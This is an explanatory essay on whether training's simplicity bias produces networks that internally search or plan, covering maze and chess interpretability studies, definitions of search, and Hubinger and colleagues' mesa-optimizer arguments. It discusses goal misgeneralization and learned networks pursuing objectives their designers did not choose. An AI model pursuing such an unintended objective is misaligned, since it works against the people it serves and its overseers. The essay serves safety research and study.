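# Does simplicity bias push trained networks toward internal search and planning?

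## Trained networks and the question of what they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic process that sets them. Engineers choose the task, the data and the shape of the network, but training finds the method the network uses to reach its answers. Several very different methods may score equally well. For example, one network may have stored the answers to its training cases, while another works each answer out. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the two apart on those cases, but they may behave quite differently on a new kind of case.

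What a network learns matters most when the network takes actions. A network that chooses actions by predicting their results might handle situations its designers didn't foresee, but it might do so in pursuit of an objective they didn't choose. Whether training tends to produce such networks depends partly on simplicity bias, the tendency of a training process to favor, among solutions that fit the data, those that are simple by some stated measure. If planning is a simple way to do well on hard tasks, training could produce networks that plan even if nobody intended it to.

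### What training does

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. The number of layers is fixed, so every forward pass has the same number of sequential steps, however hard the input is. The values that the neurons produce are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people often call them all "weights".

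To train the network, engineers need a loss: a number that is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is high if the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a network that plays a game, the engineers usually start from a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more probable (reinforcement learning). Gradient descent then does the adjusting. It works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

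new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times, usually on small batches of examples. The formula contains no term for how the network gets its answers, so a table of stored answers and a clever procedure get the same update if they produce the same loss and the same slopes.

Engineers can add terms to the loss. The most common is weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It makes every training step also shrink each weight slightly towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty.

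### Many ways to fit the same data

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a network has learned anything general, so researchers also test it on data held back from training. The gap between the two scores used to worry theorists because most practical networks are overparameterised, meaning they have many more parameters than training examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts that such networks do well on unseen data, although conventional wisdom held that they should do badly.

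Why was that a puzzle? Take three data points, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x passes through all of them. So do the curves y = x³ and y = x⁵. At x = 2, which is not in the data, the three give 2, 8 and 32. The data cannot settle which is right, so something else has to. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a soft preference for simple solutions is enough, and illustrates it with a polynomial whose loss has two parts:

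loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The penalty on wⱼ, the coefficient of xʲ, grows with j. In the three-point example, the penalty is γ for the line, γ³ for the cubic and γ⁵ for the fifth-power curve, so the line has the smallest. The other two curves remain available if they are needed to fit the data. Ordinary weight decay penalizes every coefficient at the same rate, so it would leave the three curves tied, since each has a single nonzero coefficient equal to 1. Even in this small problem, which curve counts as simplest depends on how the penalty is written.

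Real networks have this freedom to an extreme degree. In the experiments of *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard image classifiers reached zero training error even when random labels had replaced the true ones. They did no better than chance on unseen images, because the random labels had no pattern to learn. The same kind of network, trained the same way, can therefore learn either a useful rule or a set of arbitrary associations.

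Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested how networks that memorize their training labels handle new inputs. They trained 20 networks on the same photographs with the same random labels, changing only the random starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images their predictions grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Another 20 networks, trained on the true labels, disagreed little on either set. Fitting random labels also took larger networks as the number of images grew, as one would expect if each answer needs its own storage. A plain lookup table does not fully describe these networks, though. For reasons Attri and Guth do not know, each image needed fewer showings before the network had fitted it when the training set was larger, even when the images were pure noise.

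### A network in a maze

Mazes are a convenient setting for the rest of the question because a good solution is easy to recognize and researchers have studied the internals of several maze-solving networks. Suppose a network receives a picture of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. In one forward pass, it outputs the probabilities of moving up, down, left and right. The mouse moves, the network receives the new picture, and the process repeats until the mouse reaches the cheese. Training rewards the network for reaching the cheese, and several methods could earn that reward.

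- Memorisation: the network stores the right move for each picture it met in training. The cost grows with the number of pictures, and in a new maze the store is of no use.
- A heuristic: the network maps some recognisable feature to a move, for instance "go up or right wherever there is no wall". This does well if the cheese is usually in the top-right corner, and fails when it is somewhere else.
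- A general rule: the network treats every dead end as solid wall, then does the same with the dead ends this creates, until only one corridor joins the mouse to the cheese. In a maze without loops this always works, wherever the cheese is, and it never compares one route with another.
- Planning: the network extends several possible routes from the mouse's square, predicts where each one leads, and takes the first step of the best.

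A real network may well mix these. On enough mazes with the cheese in the corner, all four could earn close to full reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a network trained to control a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was then put in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. It found its way through the corridors competently, so it had not simply gotten lost.

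In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from the same line of work, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (a type of layer suited to images). Its training mazes had the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. They collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them, so "it goes to the corner" was too simple a description. They could predict the outcome 82% of the time from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. The network's behaviour in new mazes therefore depended on the layout in ways that the training mazes had not revealed.

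What a network learns also depends on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 networks to reach a yellow line in small mazes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the particular mazes. They then offered each network a green line and a yellow gem. Most still moved efficiently, but many went for the line and others for the gem. The networks received images as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow shows up in both red and green. Some networks probably learned to detect the target through the green values and others through the red, and either worked during training. In a further run of 512 networks, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. These are toy mazes, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in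 Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the seed could also substantially change how well large image classifiers performed on corrupted images.

Testing a network on more inputs would catch the green-line cases, but it would not always reveal the network's method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The inputs are pixel coordinates, and there are few enough that the comparison covers all of them. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from gradient descent. Their internal structures had almost nothing in common. The evolved network built the skull from reusable parts, while the one from gradient descent split the same regularities into disconnected and redundant pieces.

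Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the corresponding point about search using the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle, and the resulting cap does this well without running any search itself. Whether a network searches (they call one that does a mesa-optimizer) is likewise a fact about its internal structure, so finding out requires examining that structure.

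### Looking inside

Researchers can study what a network has learned with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property from the network's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning that they base the prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) probed a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 9.6 million parameters. It receives each maze as text that lists which squares connect, then gives the start and the target. They trained one probe for each possible wall on the activations at a single position in the text, just before the network begins to write its route. The probes could reconstruct most of the maze from those activations, so the network had evidently combined the scattered list of connections into something like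 a map.

The other way is to intervene by changing an internal state during a forward pass and observing the effect on the output. Mini and colleagues found 11 groups of activations, about halfway through their network, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they copied in these activations from a run with the cheese elsewhere, a method called activation patching, the network's favoured move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the groups also carry a little other information. The researchers also set just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese. A related method is to erase a piece of information from the activations and check whether performance suffers.

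A probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information the probe reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give several reasons. The probe may have picked up a different property that is correlated with the one of interest. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A sufficiently flexible probe can also compute the property itself from information that the network never combined. Researchers can partly address this last problem with a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the network computed that property. But even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is available.

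In the maze networks, reading a map was easier than showing that the network used it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues could read a map from their network's activations, but pushing the activations along the directions their probes had found did not steer the network well. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied the problem again with new networks and a tool that splits activations into separate features without labels from the researcher. In one of their two networks, each connection between squares involved a pair of features, one specific to that connection and one generic. A single probe direction would have disturbed both, which may be why the earlier attempts failed. Using the features they had found, Spies and colleagues could switch a connection on and get a route that fitted the altered maze, though switching connections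 off worked less well.

Interventions can also miss information that a network uses. If researchers erase some information and nothing changes, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. Mini and colleagues similarly found that moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 groups, so other parts of the network must track the cheese as well. Even with better tools, proving that a network uses its map of the walls would not prove that it plans. A planner needs such a map, but so does the dead-end rule, and a good heuristic might use part of it. Evidence for planning has to show what the network computes from the map.

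Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that, as tasks grow more varied, training will increasingly favour networks that search for good actions at run time, and so will tend to produce planners. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues describe the alternative, that training mostly produces vast collections of simple heuristics, even where the behaviour looks planned.

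## What counts as search, planning or a heuristic

Jenner and colleagues give an example of a heuristic from chess. A fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, is often strong, and a network could learn to recognize its shape on the current board without working out what happens next. Like the rule of going up or right in a maze, this heuristic maps recognizable features to an answer and works only in some cases. For instance, it fails when the opponent can take the knight.

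Search is harder to pin down. Researchers who disagree about whether trained networks search are sometimes just using different definitions.

### Narrow and broad definitions of search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that meets this definition, and the base optimizer is the training process that produced it. The base objective is the criterion that training uses, such as reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to choose between its options, and it can differ from the base objective. An objective inferred from behaviour alone proves little about whether a system is an optimizer, since even a bottle cap has a trivial "behavioural objective" of behaving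 like a bottle cap.

This definition does not explain what searching is, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer". Ivan Vendrov proposed reading search narrowly as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences", as quoted in johnswentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). On this reading, search is a matter of degree, since a program that rates a million moves before choosing one is a clear case while a program that rates two is barely searching.

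johnswentworth thinks this leaves out most of what people do when they plan, and defines general-purpose search by what goes in and what comes out. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The example is a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a full calendar finds a free slot first, then picks a store near wherever they will be at that time, and never lists whole plans to compare them. Evaluating consequences is then a way to check whether the search did its job, and need not be a step inside it.

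That seems to let in too much. In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut gives the example of matrix inversion, a standard way to fit a line to data. Take a line y = ax and the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best slope comes straight from a formula:

a = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 2/2 = 1

A line-fitting formula takes any set of points and returns the best line without evaluating any other line. A lookup table also evaluates no alternatives, because it only retrieves a stored answer to each problem.

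The reply is that the definition requires generality, which excludes methods that handle only a few problems. This works against a small table but is less convincing against the formula, which handles infinitely many problems of one kind. Whether the definition excludes the formula depends on how broad "fairly broad" is. Sourbut anticipated this reply but still found the definition slightly too general, and preferred to keep the word for procedures that propose options and then weigh them.

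A reasonable middle definition of search is generating or considering several candidates, evaluating them and returning a good one, where a candidate can be part of a plan. This excludes the formula and the table but can include much of the shopper's reasoning. The choice of definition matters in the dispute over whether search is practical for networks, because Vendrov's doubts are about the narrow kind, while johnswentworth's reply is about the broad kind.

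### Planning without a rival plan

Planning means choosing present actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into three conditions: the system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. It doesn't need a separate component to simulate its environment, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. Search and planning overlap, but a network that compared several possible labels for a photograph would be searching without planning.

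Work on language models often uses a weaker notion of planning. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning if it internally represents a later word, and that representation causes it to write both the word and a context that fits it. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" might write "an" because it already represents "accountant".

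Neither condition requires the model to consider another word or evaluate what would follow from it. By Bush and colleagues' standard, a model that meets both conditions could be doing only look-ahead, which means representing and using future states or moves, whether or not the system compares alternatives. The claim that a language model plans may therefore be weaker than the same claim about a game-playing network.

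### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use "optimization" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, get feedback and try another, and only its final choice matters. Gradient descent, for example, may pass through many bad settings of the weights before it reaches a good one. In a control process, every step matters because there is only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try several routes and then choose the best.

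Selection and control can be nested. A chess program is a controller during a game, since it can't take its moves back, but before each move it runs a selection process over possible continuations. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best way known to build a powerful one, though it is not the only way. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from formulas (Demski is unsure whether real ones do). Such a missile would pursue an objective competently, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer would exclude it.

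A network that does not search could still pursue an objective its designers did not choose. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary for that, or even sufficient. Demski ends up unsure whether the distinction between selection and control classifies objects or only ways of analysing them. For example, someone asking whether a chess program wins would see control, while someone asking how the same program examines the game tree would see selection.

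### Four things that go by the same name

Look-ahead along one line of moves is the least demanding thing that people call search or planning. Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles that each come with a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides, and looked for signs that the network represented the later moves in that sequence. A network could represent the third move of the best line and use it to choose the first without representing any worse line.

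To compare several lines, the network has to represent at least two of them, evaluate them, and choose based on those evaluations. This is search in the middle sense above, and it is also planning when the lines consist of future actions.

A retargetable planner takes its goal as a separate input, so the same machinery can plan for a new goal. In many hand-written algorithms, the goal is easy to find. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game programs, where the goal is set by a function that evaluates positions. johnswentworth expects retargetability in any solver that breaks problems into parts, because each part has its own goal. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento helps in finding one from Los Angeles to Seattle, and the same procedure can do both. But a chess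 network could compare many lines of play and still not be retargetable if winning at chess is built into every evaluation it makes. Retargetability matters for safety because engineers could in principle find a separate goal and replace it.

The fourth case is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained to imitate the results of search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to evaluate positions and moves from 10 million games, and trained transformers to predict its evaluations. The resulting network plays at grandmaster level with no explicit search (no search program runs alongside it). The network may have learned very good heuristics for guessing what Stockfish would find, or it may do some form of lookahead internally, and neither its training nor the lack of a search program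 shows which.

### Some hard cases

A system can have a changeable goal without being a planner. A thermostat explicitly represents a target temperature, which anyone can change by turning a dial. It switches the heating on or off by comparing the current temperature with that target. But it doesn't compare options or predict anything, so it is a controller that doesn't search.

A lookup table of optimal moves is the reverse case, because it plays perfectly without searching. Tic-tac-toe has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, so a complete table is easy to store, and it could make the same moves as a program that searches every game to the end. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns the output for each input separately is never a mesa-optimizer. A table filled in by a search program is an extreme case of imitation.

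A\* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding short routes. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest score:

f = g + h

Here g is the length of the route so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. In a maze, h can be the straight-line distance to the cheese, ignoring the walls. Suppose one partial route has covered 3 squares and is 5 from the cheese, for a score of 8, and another has covered 2 and is 7 away, for a score of 9. A\* extends the first, and switches to the second if walls raise the first one's score above 9. This is search on both the narrow and the broad definition, and it works for any start and destination. Programmers also call h a heuristic, so finding heuristics inside a network doesn't rule out search. It depends on whether the heuristics produce the answer directly or guide a comparison.

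The definitions differ most in how they classify a solver that breaks a problem into subproblems. Suppose a route involves ten choices with three options each, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. If the solver works out that every good route passes through one junction halfway, it can treat each half separately and has only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 half-routes to consider. Most of the solver's success comes from finding the junction, which hardly counts as search under the narrow definition. Leon Lang, another commenter on johnswentworth's post, asked whether such a solver must still enumerate options somewhere. johnswentworth answered that enumeration is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work goes into making it small. *Searching for Search* adds that the candidates in a search might be threats or constraints rather than complete plans, so a researcher who looks only for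 complete plans in the activations could miss the search.

Whether a chess network that outputs a move in one forward pass is using search, planning or a heuristic depends on its internals and may vary from position to position. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that their network looks ahead in every position, and they note that human players also judge many positions without calculating moves ahead.

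### What would count as evidence

Behaviour is the weakest evidence of search or planning, because good heuristics can also produce strong play and some subtler signs of planning. Bush and colleagues studied networks that do better when given extra computation before acting, as a planner would, but they count this only as planning-like behaviour and went on to examine the networks' internals. A bad move doesn't prove that no look-ahead took place either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors override look-ahead.

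Information about the future that a probe finds in a network's activations need not be a plan. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but the task needs no planning. A probe might also do the planning itself, so Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones that received only the raw board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a decoder that must produce the whole plan at once, so it cannot extend a vague plan step by step. The checklist for emergent planning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes whether the plan improves over successive internal steps and whether the agent revises it when a route is blocked or inferior.

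Interventions are the strongest evidence, provided they alter the plan and don't just damage the network. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) suppress a feature that represents a future word. They call it planning only if the next word changes, at least one word in between changes, and the future word disappears. If suppression has an effect only just before the future word, they call it improvisation. If the word was already in the prompt, or the output turns to nonsense, they classify the case as "can't say".

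For games, the choice of what to alter matters. Jenner and colleagues picked small changes to the board that greatly affected the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's, since simple heuristics should mostly ignore such changes. To test whether a network compares two lines of play, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, corrupted the squares involved in one line and checked whether the network switched to the other. Bush and colleagues tried to steer their network onto a longer route by adding directions taken from their probes, and repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

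Showing that a network plans takes more than showing that its goal can be swapped. Mini and colleagues could often send their network's mouse to a different part of the maze by changing a single activation, but a heuristic that heads for a marked spot would respond the same way. For imitation, training records show what the network learned from. It is harder to establish whether the network imitates without planning, because the evidence is mostly failures to find a plan, and the methods can miss one that is there.

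| | Behaviour (weakest) | Probes | Interventions (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead along one line | The network finds moves that pay off only several moves later, where simple rules mislead | Probes read later moves of the chosen line better than a baseline that sees only the input | Altering a represented later move changes the present move as expected |
| Comparison of several lines | Extra computation helps, especially where an attractive option fails late | Probes read rival lines or partial plans, with evaluations that predict which one wins | Corrupting one line shifts the choice to its rival, and so does lowering only its evaluation |
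| Planner with a swappable goal | The network acts well at once on goals absent from training | Probes find the goal in a consistent form, separate from the plan | Overwriting only the goal produces a competent new plan, for many different goals, and the new plan passes the tests above |
| Imitation of search without internal planning | The network matches its teacher on familiar cases, mistakes included, and falls behind on unfamiliar ones that need long calculation | Probes read the teacher's answer, but later moves no better than the baseline | Erasing information about later moves leaves the choice unchanged, while altering features of the present position changes it |

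## The argument that compression favours an internal optimizer

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had no clear case of a mesa-optimizer and expected them mainly in more advanced systems, so they argued from theory. They gave two reasons why training might produce one. First, a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour, and training tends to favour short descriptions. Second, in a varied environment, working out a good action on the spot may take less effort than preparing for every situation in advance. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, so either could fail while the other holds.

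### Search as a short description

Written out as numbered premises, the compression argument runs:

1. Among solutions that perform well, training favours simple ones.
2. Some tasks need complex behaviour, so a list of what to do in each situation would be very long.
3. A search procedure plus an objective describes that behaviour much more briefly.
4. Training can reach such a procedure by adjusting the weights in small steps.
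5. So, on those tasks, training tends to produce a network that contains such a procedure.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that a stronger bias towards simplicity increases the incentive to find a compressed policy "such as a mesa-optimizer", other things being equal.

Their example is a network that has to output a path through the same maze every time. To perform well, it only needs to learn that path. But if the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn takes up a lot of space, while a general path-finding algorithm is fairly short. A training process that selected for short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

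As an invented example, suppose the route passes n junctions with two choices at each, so listing the turns takes n bits. Suppose also that a path-finding program takes 2,000 bits however large the maze is, because it reads the layout from the input. The program is then shorter than the list only if the route has more than 2,000 junctions.

### How the premises hold up

A good deal of evidence supports the claim that training favours simple solutions (premise 1). Hubinger and colleagues list several possible sources of the bias, including explicit penalties, the network's design and its limited size. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which means minimising the total bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data given the model. The theory predicts that a network will start with a simple shortcut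 and move to a more complex feature only when there is enough data for that feature to save more bits in describing the data than it adds to the description of the model. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks went through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor. This supports the premise, but it also implies that a network with too little data would stay with a shortcut, such as going up or right in every maze. The experiment was also about which features networks use, and choosing between features is a much smaller step than acquiring a search procedure.

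It is harder to say what "simple" means. According to the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, Hubinger's measure is the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that the weights implement. Search does well on that measure because a loop written once can run a million times. In a comment on johnswentworth's post about general-purpose search, Vendrov objected that weight decay favours a small weight norm, which may not go with short code. johnswentworth argued that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible weights and is easier for training to find. Vendrov doubted this too, because if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about 2 before performance fell sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought that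 a solution with half its directions free was already a very broad target. Defenders of the premise sometimes also cite double descent, in which test error falls again as networks grow past the size that just fits the data.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes measuring the simplicity of the function a network computes, regardless of how the weights implement it. The measure is the degree of nonlinearity in a polynomial approximation of the function. If training favours this kind of simplicity, that would be a problem for the compression argument, because a network that searches and one that doesn't could compute the same function and would then be equally simple.

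Tasks vary a lot in whether they need complex behaviour (premise 2). A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need a search procedure for it. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but one broad strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. The argument applies to complex tasks like these, where the details vary but the underlying structure stays the same. It doesn't apply to random labels, which image classifiers can also fit, because they are very complex but have no short description for any procedure to exploit.

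Premise 3 is the weakest of the four, partly because the maze example compares search only with memorisation. For simplicity bias to favour search, search would have to be shorter than every other method that performs as well. The dead-end rule for mazes without loops is also short, but it isn't search. A bias towards short code would favour general methods over memorisation without favouring search over this rule.

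Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, where one commenter pointed out that search generalizes well only if the system can identify its options, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate those outcomes. In the maze, all of this is either in the input or trivial. In a less tidy environment, the network has to learn a model of the world, which may take far more space than the few lines of search that use it. Heuristics also have to encode facts about the world, but only those that affect their answers. It is not obvious whether the heuristics or the search with its world model would be shorter.

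Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise the main doubt about whether training can reach a search procedure (premise 4). Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a mesa-optimizer only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way. But a search algorithm may not help at all until a large part of it is in place, because a network gains nothing from generating options it can't evaluate. They expect larger networks, and networks that can store intermediate results from one step to the next, to make such a procedure easier to reach. They also expect a penalty on running time to work against it.

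Later evidence on this premise is mixed. Bush and colleagues studied planning that emerged in game-playing networks with no built-in planner, which suggests that gradient descent can produce planning in at least some settings. But the skull-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues compared show that gradient descent can miss a more economical organization. Some writers see grokking as a small-scale demonstration of the whole argument, but even if a network that groks has learned a general rule, it would take separate evidence to show that the rule is a search procedure.

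### The argument from diverse environments

The other argument is about optimization power rather than simplicity. Optimization power is measured in bits, and each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one move out of eight takes three bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning heuristics, or the network can supply them at run time by searching. Heuristics have to work in whatever situation comes up, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

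They turn this into a toy model, in which training picks the value of x that maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x

- N is the number of different instances of the environment, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- P is the total optimization power that training applies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the network itself applies at run time, in each instance.
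- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to get a network capable of x bits of run-time optimization.

The rest of the training effort, P − f(x), goes into tuning the policy directly. It can't be negative, and training has to divide it among the N instances. The network can apply all of x to the one instance it is in, so x isn't divided. The formula therefore gives the total number of bits applied to each instance.

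If P = 1000 and f(x) = 50x, each bit of run-time optimization requires 50 bits of training. Then x can be at most 20, which uses the whole budget.

| Number of instances | x = 0 (only precomputed tuning) | x = 10 | x = 20 (only run-time optimization) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| N = 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| N = 100 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

With 10 instances, precomputed tuning gives each instance 100 bits, compared with 20 from run-time optimization. With 100 instances, tuning gives only 10 bits each, so run-time optimization is better. The two methods are equal at N = 50, because each extra bit at run time takes 50 bits away from tuning, which reduces tuning's contribution to each instance by 50/N bits. Doubling P would double the best score for both methods, so they would still be equal at N = 50.

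That last result depends on the assumed f. If search is hard to reach by small steps, training may have to use 600 bits to assemble a search procedure before gaining the first bit of benefit. Only 400 bits then remain, enough for x = 8, and the switch moves to N = 125. More training now lowers the switch point, to about N = 71 when P = 2000. The shape of f can also change how sudden the switch is. If f(x) = 5x², each extra bit takes more training than the one before, and the best x rises gradually, from 1 at N = 10 to 10 at N = 100.

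Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Two of them do most of the work.

The model assumes that every instance needs its own policy, so training on one instance doesn't help with another. Heuristics are usually useful because they do carry over. If 100 mazes need only 20 different policies between them, training can divide its effort by 20 instead of 100, and tuning wins again, by 50 bits to 20. The dead-end rule is an extreme case, since one policy covers every maze without loops and N is effectively 1. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that N is somewhat vague. For example, it isn't clear whether an environment with the same broad features every time but random details is more diverse than one with two broad types and little variation within each. They suggest holding diversity fixed at every level except one and varying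 that. This makes the model coherent, but it doesn't determine what N is for chess or office work.

The other assumption is that f does not depend on N, so a network capable of x bits of search is equally hard to produce however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this holds because optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. A commenter on the forum version called the original statement of this "blatantly false", because efficient search exploits knowledge about the problem, and training has to put that knowledge into the network. For instance, finding the longest path is hard in general but easy in a graph whose arrows never lead back to an earlier point, if the algorithm uses that fact. One co-author agreed that f would vary with the environment and said the question was how much. The co-author suspected that environments differ mostly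 in how much optimization they need, while the commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly".

The argument does not require full independence. If f(x) = (50 + 0.5N)x, the resources needed for search rise with diversity, but run-time optimization is still favoured from N = 100 on. If f(x) = 2Nx, tuning is better at every N. The argument depends on whether the resources needed to produce a searcher grow more slowly than the number of distinct policies it replaces. Chess, Go and shogi illustrate both possibilities, since the same tree search works for all three but each game needs its own learned heuristics to guide it.

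### Where heuristics may be enough

Hubinger and colleagues did not think that, on balance, training favoured search in most networks of 2019. Developers used vastly more computation to train a network than to run it, so it seemed better to do most of the optimization during training and produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. They saw chess, Go and shogi as exceptions, because the best programs combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. They suggested that a network that played chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search of its own.

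The same commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' forum version disagreed, and expected that a very large collection of heuristics could play chess well with enough capacity and training. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, remains strong without its tree search after training. The author estimated its strength without search at about International Master level, short of superhuman, and suspected that the network was already doing some search internally. The commenter also noted that AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game as a perfect simulator. The systems that played the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such simulator and used no comparable tree search, and training seemed to have done most of the optimization.

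Ruoss and colleagues' grandmaster-level transformer has since shown that a single network can hold much more chess skill than one might expect from the 2019 argument. This is evidence against the need for a hand-written search, but the network may search internally, so the claim about learned search remains open.

Heuristics should fail on some tasks. Another commenter proposed a game that starts with a random string of characters. On each turn the player adds an A or a B, and a standard scrambling function (SHA-256) then replaces the string with its hash. The player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. About half of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of moves win, so a player who tries sequences out will soon find a good one. But the hash destroys any visible pattern, so a rule based on how the string looks should do little better than guessing. The defender of heuristics accepted the example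 and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, adding that they didn't yet know how to define those. The disagreement is then about how much of the world resembles the hash game. Most of the world is far more regular, which helps heuristics, but they can still fail when a task involves a long chain of exact consequences.

### Pressure from novelty

Thane Ruthenis, in another comment on johnswentworth's post, argued that the focus on simplicity leaves out a more direct influence. Agents in the real world often face new problems, for which they can't have memorised even roughly correct responses. If failure is fatal, this creates "a direct pressure" towards generality, not merely a bias. Ruthenis compared this to training that doesn't repeat its examples, and expected the pressure to be stronger still when selection favours agents that thrive in entirely new environments. johnswentworth agreed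 that this was an important omission.

In Ruthenis's argument, the pressure towards a general solver comes from performance. If a training process with no preference for simple solutions shows the network the same maze a million times, a stored path gets full reward, and nothing pushes the network towards a general solver. If every maze is new, the stored path fails on the next one and the loss goes up. Hubinger and colleagues' single-maze example works only if training favours short descriptions, while Ruthenis's argument would work without that preference, as long as the situations keep changing. Ruthenis's argument is closer to the argument from diverse environments, which also doesn't rely on simplicity.

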